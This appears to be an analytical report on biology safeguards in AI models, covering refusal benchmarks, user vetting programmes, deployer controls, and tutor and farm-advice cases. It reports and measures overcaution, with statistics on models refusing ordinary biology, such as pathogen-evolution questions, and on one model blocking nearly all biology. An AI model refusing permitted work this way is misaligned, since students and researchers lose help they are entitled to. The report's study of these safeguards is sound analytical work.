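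BioTIER also counted blocks by filters as refusals, yet GPT-5.5 answered nearly all of BioTIER's harmless prompts. A filter causes over-refusal only if harmless requests resemble the ones it is meant to block, so the choice of prompts matters more than whether there is a filter.

BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be short and conceptual. Of the 144 prompts, 84 are about ordinary fields such as cell biology and genetics, and the other 60 ask for general or well-known information on riskier topics. RefusalBench consists entirely of professional protein design tasks, and many routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal contain words such as "pathogen". One of these routine tasks resembles research on antivenom.

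The results within each benchmark support this explanation. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of BioTIER's 60 harmless prompts on riskier topics (38%) but only 10 of the 84 on ordinary biology (12%). Three of those 10 came from the six prompts on protein engineering, the subject of RefusalBench. In RefusalBench, the Claude models refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of those to design an enzyme, although every target was an ordinary human protein.

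SecureBio argues that cautious models mostly make mistakes on borderline questions, not on truly benign biology. That is broadly right, but one in eight is a high refusal rate for ordinary biology, and the borderline questions include material that students need. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused five of the six harmless prompts about how pathogens evolve, a standard topic in university biology. Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

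Some of the disagreement is about policy. Wintermute and colleagues say their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" ones that an ideal agent would never refuse. SecureBio would withhold some detailed dual-use research from the public, so it might consider a few refusals of these tasks correct. BioTIER is therefore the better guide for a school tutor, and the other two are better for a company that wants an AI research assistant.

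The hosting service can also affect refusal rates. Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of the dual-use prompts in RefusalBench but fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER. Weidener and colleagues accessed the model through a third-party service, and a filter there might have caused many of the refusals. If so, the *J* of 0.04 reflects that service's behavior more than Kimi's.

### Would more reasoning help?

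Wintermute and colleagues think that refusals mostly follow the surface wording of a request, because the combinations that refused routine tasks more often also refused concealed hazards more often, with a correlation of 0.91 (the maximum is 1). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same correlation could arise if some developers are stricter than others and their models refuse more of everything. The researchers had also kept obvious warning words out of the tasks with concealed hazards, which made those tasks harder for a filter to recognise.

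The researchers then asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable rather than carry it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok models rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. The researchers take this as a preliminary sign that reasoning can uncover risks that filters miss.

But the change also made GPT-5.5 refuse more legitimate work. In one set-up, the model itself refused 20% of the routine tasks, compared with about 4% when it was simply asked to do the work. The filter blocked another 40%. Asking a model whether a task is dangerous may therefore raise its false positives more than its recall, but the filters blocked so many tasks that too few of the models' own decisions remain to confirm this.

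### Errors on proteins with two uses

The few mistakes an accurate classifier makes can show which cases are hardest. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, trained a classifier to separate requests for harmful proteins from requests for benign ones. They started with a model trained on biomedical articles and gave it 300 examples of each kind of request. The classifier caught 624 of 631 new harmful requests and wrongly flagged three of 300 new benign ones.

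All ten mistakes involved proteins with both useful and harmful associations. A public database lists the seven missed proteins as toxins, but scientists also study them for purposes such as treating heart disease, developing antibiotics and understanding farm chemistry. One of the three false alarms was a protein from tick saliva that researchers study as a way to prevent blood clots. The other two were proteins from disease-causing bacteria, and scientists study one as an antimicrobial and the other for its effect on inflammation.

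Quan and colleagues conclude that a single request doesn't always contain enough information to reveal its purpose. Ten mistakes are too few to prove that a protein's double role caused them, especially since many toxins have medical uses and the classifier got most toxins right. But we would expect this pattern if the remaining errors came from real overlap in the subject rather than careless training. If so, adding more examples of the same kind might do little to remove them.

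The low error rate also warrants some caution because the benign requests came from proteins with no toxin-related label in the database, and the researchers checked that the prompts mentioned no toxins or pathogens. Questions from a virology course would be a much harder test.

### The same models a few weeks later

Developers can change a model's safeguards without changing its name. On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated BioTIER on four models they had first tested in May, using the same prompts and grading.

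| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | In July |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

The longest gap between the two tests was just over seven weeks. In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter outside the model, but by July almost all of them did, so Google evidently added one. The reasons for the declines in GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 are less clear.

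All four models' scores on the harmless prompts stayed within about two percentage points. Gemini's new filter therefore stopped many more dangerous requests while refusing hardly any more harmless ones, at least on this test. It might do worse on professional protein design. Weidener and colleagues tested Gemini in May, so their low figure of 3.8% for harmless prompts may predate the filter.

These changes make a published score a poor basis for a long-term decision. A supplier that chose GPT-5.5 for a tutor in May because of its safety record would have had a noticeably more permissive product by July, possibly without being told. It would have to run its own test questions regularly to detect the change.

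Models still rarely refuse more than 90% of dangerous prompts. According to SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER and answered 99% of the harmless ones. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 13 models on the dangerous prompts, and Beam had the second-highest refusal rate, at 64.6%.

### Open-weight models

No open-weight model in SecureBio's study refused half of the dangerous prompts. OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%, while the company's closed model GPT-5 refused 73.4%. When Quan and colleagues tested models with harmful protein requests, all 17 that they classed as open-weight refused fewer than 6%. Ten of the 15 closed models they tested refused fewer than half.

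A low refusal rate is less worrying in a model that is too weak to help. Quan and colleagues used prediction software to estimate how often each model produced a plausible harmful protein. Among ten models that refused nothing, the estimate ranged from 0% to 24.4%, mainly because some were much better at biology than others. The software can't confirm that any of these proteins would work. Still, a permissive model could become more dangerous as its abilities improve, without any change in its refusal rate.

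An open-weight model can refuse most dangerous requests and still answer harmless ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which is open-weight, refused RefusalBench's 15 clearly dangerous prompts 89% of the time, its dual-use prompts 6.8% of the time, and its benign prompts 0.4% of the time.

In mid-2026, SecureBio estimated that open-weight models were only about four months behind closed ones in ability. It argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are freely available. This is slightly overstated, because safeguards on the best closed models still restrict access to the newest abilities for about four months. But open-weight models further weaken the case for refusing elementary questions, since somebody planning harm can ask the same questions of a model on their own computer.

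## Does knowing who is asking settle the unclear cases?

The refusal benchmarks mostly give no information about who the user is, and without it some questions have no right answer. In Wybitul's example, an immunology student and a person planning harm send identical questions about viral surface proteins, so a model that answers one of them has to answer the other. Wybitul therefore proposes that developers check who the user is.

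### How access controls would work

The proposal begins with a list of categories. A developer and outside experts would divide the broad headings of existing schemes, such as the 2012 research policy, into smaller pieces of knowledge. They would rate each piece by how often people use it for harmless and for harmful ends, then decide what a user must prove to see it.

Wybitul sketches three levels of access for pathogen biology. Basic knowledge is open to everyone. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, require an identity check, which existing services provide for about two dollars per user. Information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate.

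When the model writes an answer, a classifier decides its category, and the system looks up whether the user has the right credential. If the user doesn't, the system refuses and explains which check the user would have to pass to get the answer. If the classifier is unsure, the system can log the exchange and hold the answer for a further safety review.

Wybitul also considers training a separate model for each level of access, but a developer might then have to maintain dozens of models. Another idea is to gather each category of knowledge into its own part of one model, as the experiments with reserved weights did for biology, and check the user's credentials whenever that part becomes active. Nobody had tested this when the proposal appeared, so an ordinary classifier is the practical choice.

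With such a system, a developer could offer the check only where it now refuses everyone, or could also require it for answers that are now open to all. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same borderline question and ten of them mean harm. The numbers below are invented.

| Policy | Honest users answered | Harmful users answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer everyone | 9,990 | 10 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
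| Answer vetted users only | 4,000 | 1 |

Wybitul argues that replacing refusals with checks can be a strict improvement, because honest users gain an option and the checks can be strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries. But in the table, safety falls slightly, since one harmful user now gets an answer that nobody got before. That may be acceptable in exchange for 4,000 answers to honest users. Still, the harmful user who passes the checks is probably more dangerous than most of the ten, because somebody with a laboratory and a biosafety certificate can do more with the answer.

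Requiring checks for answers that are currently open burdens honest users more. To estimate how much, Wybitul imagines a badly designed system that demands a check for every pathogen question. In a keyword search of the topics of a million Claude conversations, such questions made up 0.85% of the total, and in a similar search, biology of every kind made up 2.98%. The system would therefore check a small share of all conversations but, if all the pathogen questions count as biology, about 29% of biology questions. The conversations came only from the free and Pro versions of Claude's app, and the search excluded agricultural topics, so the estimate is of little use for a company's laboratory or a farm advice line.

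### Does a credential reveal a purpose?

Some questions are clearly harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Wybitul describes the missing context as who made the request and for what purpose, but an identity check or a certificate establishes only who made it. That is some evidence of purpose, because very few certified biologists want to hurt anyone. Vetting can therefore lower the odds that a user means harm, but it can't show whether a particular user does.

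The lack of a certificate is even weaker evidence. An immunology student usually won't have one, so the system in the sketch would refuse the student in Wybitul's example. The experts could move that question to a lower category, but that would also make it easier for the person planning harm to get an answer.

Vetting users doesn't eliminate the classifier's errors either. When the classifier puts a harmless question in too high a category, a verified researcher still gets an answer, but an unverified student doesn't. Wybitul also acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work needs. In that case, no division into categories would isolate the harmful knowledge, and preventing misuse would depend entirely on vetting users.

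### Vetting in practice

OpenAI has moved substantially towards relying on vetting. In April 2026 it launched a specialised model for biology and drug discovery, which it described in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). At first only approved business customers in the United States could use the model, and the companies working with OpenAI included Moderna and Amgen. On 11 September, OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide.

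OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) covers a version built on GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries," with vetting as the primary safeguard. OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers from its general models in real time. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

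The vaccine technician whose batch grew badly could now get proper help, if the manufacturer were an approved customer. Rosalind-5.5 scored 53.3% on a test of finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5.5. The gains on OpenAI's tests of useful research work were smaller, between one and eight percentage points. For many biologists, getting an answer instead of a refusal is probably a bigger change than the higher scores.

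There is a case for leaving out real-time blocking for vetted laboratories. Suppose one in a million of their requests is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only about one flag in 53,000 would be correct. A virology group would lose one answer in 20, and the monitor would almost never stop anything dangerous. Without blocking, however, OpenAI can discover a dangerous answer only after the customer has it.

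The vetting covers the applicant's mission, proposed use, governance and ability to control access. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening. After approval, the customer must restrict the model to staff with a legitimate need, and OpenAI looks for signs of misuse or work outside the approved purpose. It uses classifiers, account signals, information from customers and, where available, specialist review. It can then ask for an explanation, narrow the customer's access or end it. The system card gives no figures for how often this monitoring catches misuse.

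OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out another arrangement, for the company's ordinary models. The applicant must be an organisation, and the research must fit its institutional mission. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. According to an older description of special access for select institutions, OpenAI permits more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still blocks those associated with weaponization or other acute risks.

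Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives access to Mythos, which is the same model as Fable but with looser safeguards. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. It says participants get safeguards designed for professional research, while all its other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic therefore seems to have adjusted its checks for professionals, whereas OpenAI removed its real-time checks. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, but Anthropic says life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2.

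| | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Trusted Access for Biology Research | Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Organisations doing legitimate research with public benefit and strong security | Organisations with a suitable research purpose | Vetted life sciences professionals |
| What opens up | Advanced biology on a specialised model | Some dual-use help on ordinary models | Professional research on Mythos |
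| What stays forbidden | Help with weapons and malicious hacking | The most dangerous dual-use help | Whatever the remaining safeguards cover |
| How use is monitored | Review without real-time blocking | Customers oversee access and report misuse | Data kept for 30 days by default |

Anthropic's entry for what stays forbidden is vague because the company has announced the programme without listing which biology remains off limits. A laboratory choosing between the services would have to ask Anthropic for that list.

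### A stricter line for some accounts

OpenAI also makes the limits stricter in some cases, with a tighter boundary in GPT-6 Astra for high-risk situations and tighter settings for accounts with worrying activity. Someone asking about a failed virus culture could therefore get practical help if they work in an approved laboratory, a general explanation if they are a member of the public, and perhaps less if their account has been flagged.

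This has some advantages over vetting. Ordinary users don't have to prove anything, and a user whom OpenAI flags by mistake gets less detailed answers instead of losing the whole account. But it relies on past behaviour, so it can't identify someone whose first question is the dangerous one. It may also flag students by mistake, since a term of virology produces many questions about pathogens. If a school's supplier sends every pupil's questions through one account, one pupil's odd questions might lead to vaguer answers for the whole class.

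### Five cases involving scientists

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases involving working scientists. It reported about 35 research efforts of possible concern within 30 days and could not establish intent.

Vetting programmes exist to admit working scientists, so confirming these users' profession would not have resolved the cases and might even have been misleading. An identity check would have correctly shown that a researcher at Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, was a scientist employed at a research institute.

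Three or four specialists could investigate thirty-five efforts a month if each effort took one specialist two working days. That figure isn't a rate of misuse, because some or all of the efforts may have been legitimate and the monitoring may have missed others. Nobody can calculate the monitoring's precision without knowing which efforts were dangerous. A larger sample wouldn't help, because each case would still be hard to judge.

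### A question, a conversation or an account?

Anthropic counted research efforts, not messages. A project can take months, and every message in it may be harmless.

Suppose a plant scientist asks in March what weather favours a wheat fungus, in April which varieties are susceptible to it, and in May which fungicides are losing their effect. Farm advisers discuss all of this. Together, the questions suggest a programme to breed hardier wheat, but somebody who wanted to ruin a harvest might ask them too. A classifier that reads one message at a time can't detect the pattern, and even a person who reads all three and sees that they are related can't tell which of the two purposes they serve.

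Judging a whole conversation helps when a user asks for a little more detail each time, or when an earlier message explains a later one. It doesn't help with the plant scientist, who started a new conversation each month. In that case, the developer has to keep records across conversations and judge the account.

Small errors add up over the life of an account. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless message in 2,000, a researcher who sends 2,000 messages a year has a 63% chance of at least one false flag:

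1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A rule that restricted accounts after a single flag would therefore restrict most busy researchers within a year. Requiring three flags would reduce the share to about 8%, but only if the errors were independent. A virologist's messages resemble one another, so a monitor that wrongly flags one may wrongly flag dozens.

Vetting makes accounts easier to judge because OpenAI can compare what an approved customer does with the purpose it declared, much as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention compare a company's stock with its stated use. Asking how to grow a human virus would be unusual for a wheat-breeding institute but not for a vaccine manufacturer. The comparison fails when the harmful project looks just like the declared one.

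It seems sensible to use the question and the conversation around it to decide how much detail to give, and the account's history to decide whether a human should review it. Automatically restricting accounts for many small suspicions would mostly punish people who study pathogens for a living.

### Who gets left out?

Vetting favours large institutions. OpenAI's form for its ordinary models refers to misconduct policies, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Most customers must also agree to cover third parties' claims if somebody breaks the terms. A university has lawyers and a compliance office, but a start-up with two employees may have neither. None of OpenAI's programmes offers the middle level in Wybitul's sketch, which an individual could reach with an identity check.

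Foreign laboratories have had to wait longer for access. OpenAI limited Rosalind to American customers for almost five months, and Anthropic said in September that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to international partners. This caution is not surprising, since export law also depends on who receives sensitive knowledge. Wybitul recognises that some countries have no equivalent of a given certificate and suggests approving researchers there individually until a better system exists. That would be fairer, but it would require money for reviewers.

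Students could get access through their institutions. OpenAI lists "institutionally supervised scientific education" among the approved uses, so a university might get access for a virology class. Anthropic already has a similar arrangement in a separate subscription plan for scientists. The head of an academic or nonprofit laboratory verifies their status and can then add the lab's other researchers. Neither arrangement helps an independent farm adviser or a teenager studying at home.

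How much a lack of credentials matters depends on what the public version withholds. When Fable blocked nearly all biology, a pupil without credentials couldn't use it to learn about mitochondria. If the public version refuses only practical help with dangerous organisms, hardly any pupils need vetting. Offering trusted access is therefore a poor justification for blocking most of a subject.

### Privacy and insiders

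Access controls attach a real identity to sensitive questions, and Wybitul accepts that this creates risks of surveillance and leaks. A drug company may worry more about its unpublished molecules than about its employees' names. Anthropic requires Mythos customers to let it keep their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and says it wants to look for patterns of misuse. A developer that deleted customer data immediately could not have connected the plant scientist's three questions.

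Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools that analyse usage without exposing individual conversations. Anthropic is introducing a system that leaves the data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Automated checks still run on the data, but by default the customer does any human review. This addresses much of the privacy objection, but it works less well if the customer is dishonest, because the customer would be reviewing its own conduct.

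Even an honest organisation can employ somebody who means harm. OpenAI's customers have to control internal access to the model and revoke it for people who no longer need it. These measures should catch someone using a borrowed password or an employee whose use of the model is far from the approved project, but they are much less likely to catch a scientist whose harmful work resembles the work that OpenAI approved.

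Three things partly reduce the risk from approved users. An expert already knows a lot, so a general explanation provides little uplift, although help with an experiment that keeps failing might provide more. Approved users can also be identified by their organisation, which would help investigators afterwards, and knowing this should deter some of them. Finally, OpenAI trains Rosalind to refuse help with weapons, even for approved customers. That refusal is especially important with insiders, because it doesn't depend on OpenAI having vetted the right people.

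## How can a chemistry course, a farm adviser or a biology tutor be limited?

Hardly any schoolchildren or farmers could pass the checks that OpenAI and Anthropic require before they loosen a model's safeguards. A company that supplies a school tutor or a farm advice line therefore has to build on the ordinary version of a model. It can write the model's instructions, add its own filters, choose the textbooks or manuals the model uses, and restrict accounts to enrolled pupils or registered farmers. The developer sets the rest, including the model's training, classifiers and usage policy.

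### What a deployer can change

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody outside OpenAI can override them. Next come OpenAI's system-level rules, which can vary with the product or the user's age, then the deployer's instructions, and then the user's. One root rule tells models not to give detailed, actionable steps for activities that could harm people. If the information also has legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts but leave out step-by-step instructions or calculations that could increase the risk. A deployer can't waive this rule by explaining that its users are chemistry students. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still says that neither deployers nor users can override such rules.

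Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) similarly lets deployers keep Claude to their core business or adjust some of its defaults. If a user who claims to be a nurse asks about medication overdoses, Claude should be more willing to answer when the deployer has said that it works with intensive care teams, and more cautious when the deployer wants everyone treated as an anonymous member of the public. A farm adviser's supplier could presumably use a similar statement to get franker answers about pesticides. But Claude should refuse to give real help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, whatever the deployer says and even if the user is probably doing vaccine research.

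The two companies give different examples of what to do when a deployer hasn't mentioned a topic. In OpenAI's example, a recipe app's instructions describe only its purpose, but the model should still decline to discuss sports news because doing so would go against the spirit of the instructions. Askell and colleagues think that Claude, when deployed as customer service for a software product, can typically still help with a general coding question. Coding is closer to software support than sport is to cooking, so the companies may not disagree much. But a biology tutor will get many related questions about medicine and chemistry, and a supplier that wants it to decline those should say so explicitly.

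Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes adjustable filters, including one for "dangerous content", which covers encouragement of harmful acts and instructions for them. A deployer can set how readily the filter blocks content or switch it off, but cannot change Google's built-in protections against severe harms, which include dangerous weapons. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are off by default on recent Gemini models, and they block content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not on how severe the harm would be. The strictest setting blocks content even when that probability is low, so a chemistry tutor might lose ordinary answers about explosions or poisons.

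| | Deployer can tighten | Deployer can loosen | Deployer cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subjects and most other behaviour | Lower-ranking defaults | Ban on detailed steps towards harm |
| Anthropic | Subjects and trust in users' claims | Some defaults, such as caution about medicines | Refusal to help with mass-casualty weapons |
| Google | Instructions and filter thresholds | Adjustable filters | Built-in protections against severe harms |

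Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds the people who use a deployer's product as well as the deployer, so it applies to pupils. It bans weapons work, including modifying biological or chemical agents to change their lethality, transmissibility or resistance to detection. American research policy lists similar effects. Under the *Usage Policy*, a blocked request is not in itself a violation. Schools should tell their teachers this, since harmless questions will probably cause most of the blocks.

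Deployers that want a fallback for blocked requests have to set it up themselves, on Fable and on other models. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have safety classifiers, as do the Fable and Opus models, so choosing a cheaper model doesn't necessarily avoid them. Each refusal includes the policy area that caused it.

A school knows its pupils' ages and courses, which a developer usually doesn't. Anthropic asks organisations that serve minors to add safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring. It audits these organisations periodically but leaves them to decide what their filters should block. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17, but the supplier of a school's own tutor shouldn't assume that ChatGPT's arrangements for teenagers carry over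 to it.

### Do models stay on their subject?

In 2024, several teams worked on keeping models to a topic. NVIDIA's *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) trained models to recognise when a user had changed the subject. Three of its models scored between 0.84 and 0.89 at spotting distracting messages, on a measure that combines recall and precision and has a maximum of 1. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, showed that several methods could make models refuse irrelevant requests, such as ones for poetry. GovTech Singapore built a separate detector, described in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024), for requests "irrelevant to the domain or scope specified in the system prompt". (The system prompt is the deployer's instructions.)

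A year later, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, turned each of 26 models into 21 assistants with narrow purposes, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. In English, they asked each assistant 50 relevant questions and 3,351 factual exam questions from other subjects.

| Model | Relevant questions answered | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---:|---:|
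| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% |

The best models of 2025 followed a plain subject limit quite well, while some smaller ones hardly followed it. Mistral refused nearly all off-topic questions, but it also refused about a quarter of the relevant ones, compared with about 1% for GPT-5. Current models may do better. Most of the models did much worse when off-topic questions were disguised as relevant ones.

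Lei and colleagues also tried adding a short reminder to follow the deployer's instructions. With Llama-3.3 (70B), the reminder raised the refusal rate for plain off-topic questions from 69.7% to 98.4% and barely affected relevant ones. With Gemma-3 (27B), it cut the share of relevant questions answered from 73.7% to 37.1%, so a supplier can't assume that a fix for one model will work on another.

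These tests all measure whether an assistant stays on its subject, not whether its answers are dangerous. The off-topic questions in *OffTopicEval* were harmless exam questions, so an assistant could get a perfect score and still give dangerous help within its own subject. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant which answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that this may signal weaker safeguards in general. That inference seems doubtful, because a subject limit comes from a few sentences written by the deployer, while refusals to help with weapons come mainly from the developer's training and classifiers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered more than nine in ten of the off-topic questions, but this is very little evidence of how it would respond to a request for a weapon.

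A supplier could instead tie its assistant to a set of documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* describes an assistant for railway engineers that works this way. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software finds passages related to a question and measures how similar the question is to each one:

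similarity = (*q* · *t*) / (|*q*| |*t*|)

Here *q* is the embedding of the question and *t* is the embedding of a passage. The result is close to 1 if the question and passage have similar meanings and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The assistant rejects a question if the average similarity is below 0.3, and it withholds an answer that scores below 0.5.

Suppose a biology tutor did the same with a school textbook. A question about cell division might score 0.6 and one about football 0.1. But a question about making a virus more dangerous might also score 0.6, because the textbook has a chapter on viruses. Restricting the *answers* to what the textbook contains would do more for safety, since a school-approved book is unlikely to include dangerous procedures. Similarity alone can't enforce that restriction, because an answer can resemble the book and still include details that aren't in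 it.

A supplier could also write its own rules about hazards. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested how well ten leading models and five configurable classifiers apply written policies, and found them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or a policy defined new concepts. A tutor's rules could easily have this problem, since even "Give no instructions for handling microbes, except in school experiments" has an exception. The test covered areas such as fraud and privacy, so results for biology could differ. Checking each rule separately helped, which is a reason to keep such rules few and simple and to rely on the developer for the most serious hazards.

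### School chemistry

A supplier can test existing criteria on the questions it expects. OpenAI distinguishes general explanations from actionable help, treaties and export controls list sensitive items, and export law exempts much of what universities and schools teach. Nobody wrote these criteria for tutors, and the sorting below is only an illustration.

| Question | General or actionable? | On a control list? | In a school chemistry course? |
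|---|---|---|---|
| Why do some reactions give off heat? | General | No | Yes |
| How much vinegar neutralises a spoonful of baking soda? | Actionable | No | Yes |
| Why is it dangerous to mix household cleaners? | General | Mostly not | Yes |
| What did mustard gas do to soldiers in the First World War? | General | Yes | More often in history |
| *A request for help making a toxic gas* | Actionable | Sometimes | No |

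All the criteria support explaining why reactions give off heat, but they differ on the vinegar question because its answer is a quantity the pupil can use straight away. School chemistry is full of quantities, so a tutor that gave only general explanations couldn't help with much of the homework. OpenAI avoids this problem by restricting calculations only when they could increase the risk of harm. A supplier that shortened the rule to "explain, but never give amounts" would lose that condition.

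Mustard gas is on a control list, so a filter that matched names would flag the history question even though a general account would answer it. A strict subject limit might also reject the question because it is about history. OpenAI would allow a general overview but not detailed instructions, even for historical questions. That seems right for a school, because a history essay has to cover the gas's effects but not how to make it.

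Lists also miss some dangerous requests, such as ones involving chlorine. For those, better warning signs are the level of detail and the fact that school courses don't teach such procedures.

### Farm advice

Farmers need precise instructions even more than chemistry pupils do. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) explains that useful advice has to specify formulations, dosages and timing, and depends on the crop, its growth stage, the soil and the climate. Advice such as "Use a suitable fungicide when conditions favour disease" is safe but too general to help a farmer.

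| Question | General or actionable? | Listed? | In standard farm training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What weather helps wheat stem rust spread? | General | Yes, as a plant pathogen | Yes |
| How much of this fungicide do I spray per hectare? | Actionable | Yes, as an approved product | Yes |
| How should I store ammonium nitrate fertiliser? | Actionable | Restricted in some places | Yes |
| How do I get rid of a pesticide that is now banned? | Actionable | Yes, as a banned product | Often |
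| *A request for help spreading a crop disease* | Actionable | Sometimes | No |

Official lists can have opposite effects on what a farm adviser discusses. The adviser has more reason to discuss a fungicide if it is on the national register of approved products, but a crude filter is more likely to block a fungus if it is on an export control list, even though farmers fight that fungus every year. The adviser should not recommend a banned pesticide, but a farmer who still has an old container of it needs to know where to take it.

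Most of the danger in farm advice comes from mistakes. An assistant can invent a dosage or recommend a banned product, and a farmer who trusts it may lose a crop or poison somebody. Withholding the dosage doesn't help if the farmer then guesses. But the deployer's own controls are well suited to this problem, and two recent projects show how they can work.

*KrishokTech* (2026), an advisory system for Bengali-speaking farmers, has five control stages around a replaceable model. The model drafts an answer, but software outside the model controls whether the request proceeds and whether the farmer sees a dosage. These controls matter because a farmer may ask which pesticide to spray without naming the crop. The system keeps its farming guidance in a separate index, so its maintainers can correct a passage without retraining the model. It also shows the user what stopped a request or why it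 withheld a claim.

In Ghana, *Pezego-HITL* (2026) checks each draft reply against the crop's growth stage and a database of registered pesticide ingredients, then sends it to an agronomist. This should catch many mistakes, though a farmer whose crop has a spreading disease may not be able to wait long for a reply.

Neither kind of check would reveal a bad motive. Someone planning harm could ask about using an approved product on the right crop, and the answer would pass, so the developer's hazard line is still necessary. A supplier would have to measure how often that line blocks farmers' honest questions, because the 2026 refusal benchmarks consist of research tasks and biology questions, not farm advice.

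### Biology tutoring

| Question | General or actionable? | On a control list? | In a standard course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do mitochondria do? | General | No | At school |
| How do I grow yeast for a class experiment? | Actionable | No | At school |
| Is Ebola virus a US select agent? | General | Yes | Rarely |
| Why does bird flu spread easily among chickens but rarely between people? | General | Yes | At university |
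| *A request for help making a virus more dangerous* | Actionable | Often | No |

OpenAI uses the Ebola question as an example of one that its models should answer. The answer is yes, and anyone can check it in the public regulations. Ebola being on a list does not make the question dangerous. Coverage in a standard course is good evidence that a question is safe, but school courses leave out far more harmless knowledge than they include, so a question's absence from them is poor evidence that it is dangerous.

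A biology tutor should help with the yeast experiment, even though OpenAI's 2025 definition of high-risk biology could cover it if taken literally. The easiest way for a school to prevent such refusals is to give the model the instructions for its approved experiments and let it explain them. This makes the context clear and gives the pupil a procedure that a teacher has already checked, though the developer's classifier may still block the answer.

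A supplier may have little control over which questions its tutor can answer. The pupil who asks about bird flu wants a general explanation, which OpenAI's criteria would allow. But Anthropic still blocks much of virology on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so a tutor built on either model might need the fallback to answer.

What counts as standard also depends on the course. A tutor for university virologists should discuss material that a tutor for fourteen-year-olds rarely needs, and the university can use its enrolment records to tell the two groups apart. If it describes its students in the instructions, the model may give fuller answers on ordinary topics. The university would have to apply for trusted access for work that the developer's classifiers block.

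A supplier choosing a model for a biology tutor needs to know how often it answers questions on the syllabus, how often it strays from the subject, and how reliably it withholds dangerous help. *OffTopicEval* tests subject limits with harmless questions, and BioTIER tests hazardous biology but not whether a model keeps to a school subject. Combining their scores would not predict how a tutor behaves when it must both stay on the subject and withhold dangerous help, so the supplier should test the finished product on questions from real pupils and leave tests of severe hazards to specialists.

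### When the answer is a warning

Safety advice is a borderline case in all three subjects because it has to mention the hazard. A tutor can't warn a pupil against mixing two cleaners without naming them, and a reader with bad intentions can learn from the same sentence that the mixture is harmful. This warning provides almost no uplift, since it is already printed on the bottles. ChemGuard-MS allows protective requests for a similar reason.

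For warnings, limits should depend on which action an answer makes easier, more than on whether the answer is general or actionable. "Leave the room and call for help" is an instruction, and making it vaguer would be absurd. A warning usually needs to cover what to avoid, how to recognise trouble and what to do next, but it rarely needs the amounts or conditions that would make the harm worse.

Some advice is risky because it might be wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a user who smells gas in the kitchen. The model should suggest leaving, ventilating the room if that is safe, and contacting the emergency services or the gas supplier. OpenAI considers it a violation to give a more detailed answer that includes unplugging the stove and trying to turn off the main valve. The rule behind this example is a root rule, so a deployer can't remove it.

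Askell and colleagues want Claude to give basic safety information or refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the deployer's instructions. A tutor restricted to chemistry should therefore still help if a pupil says a classmate has collapsed. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

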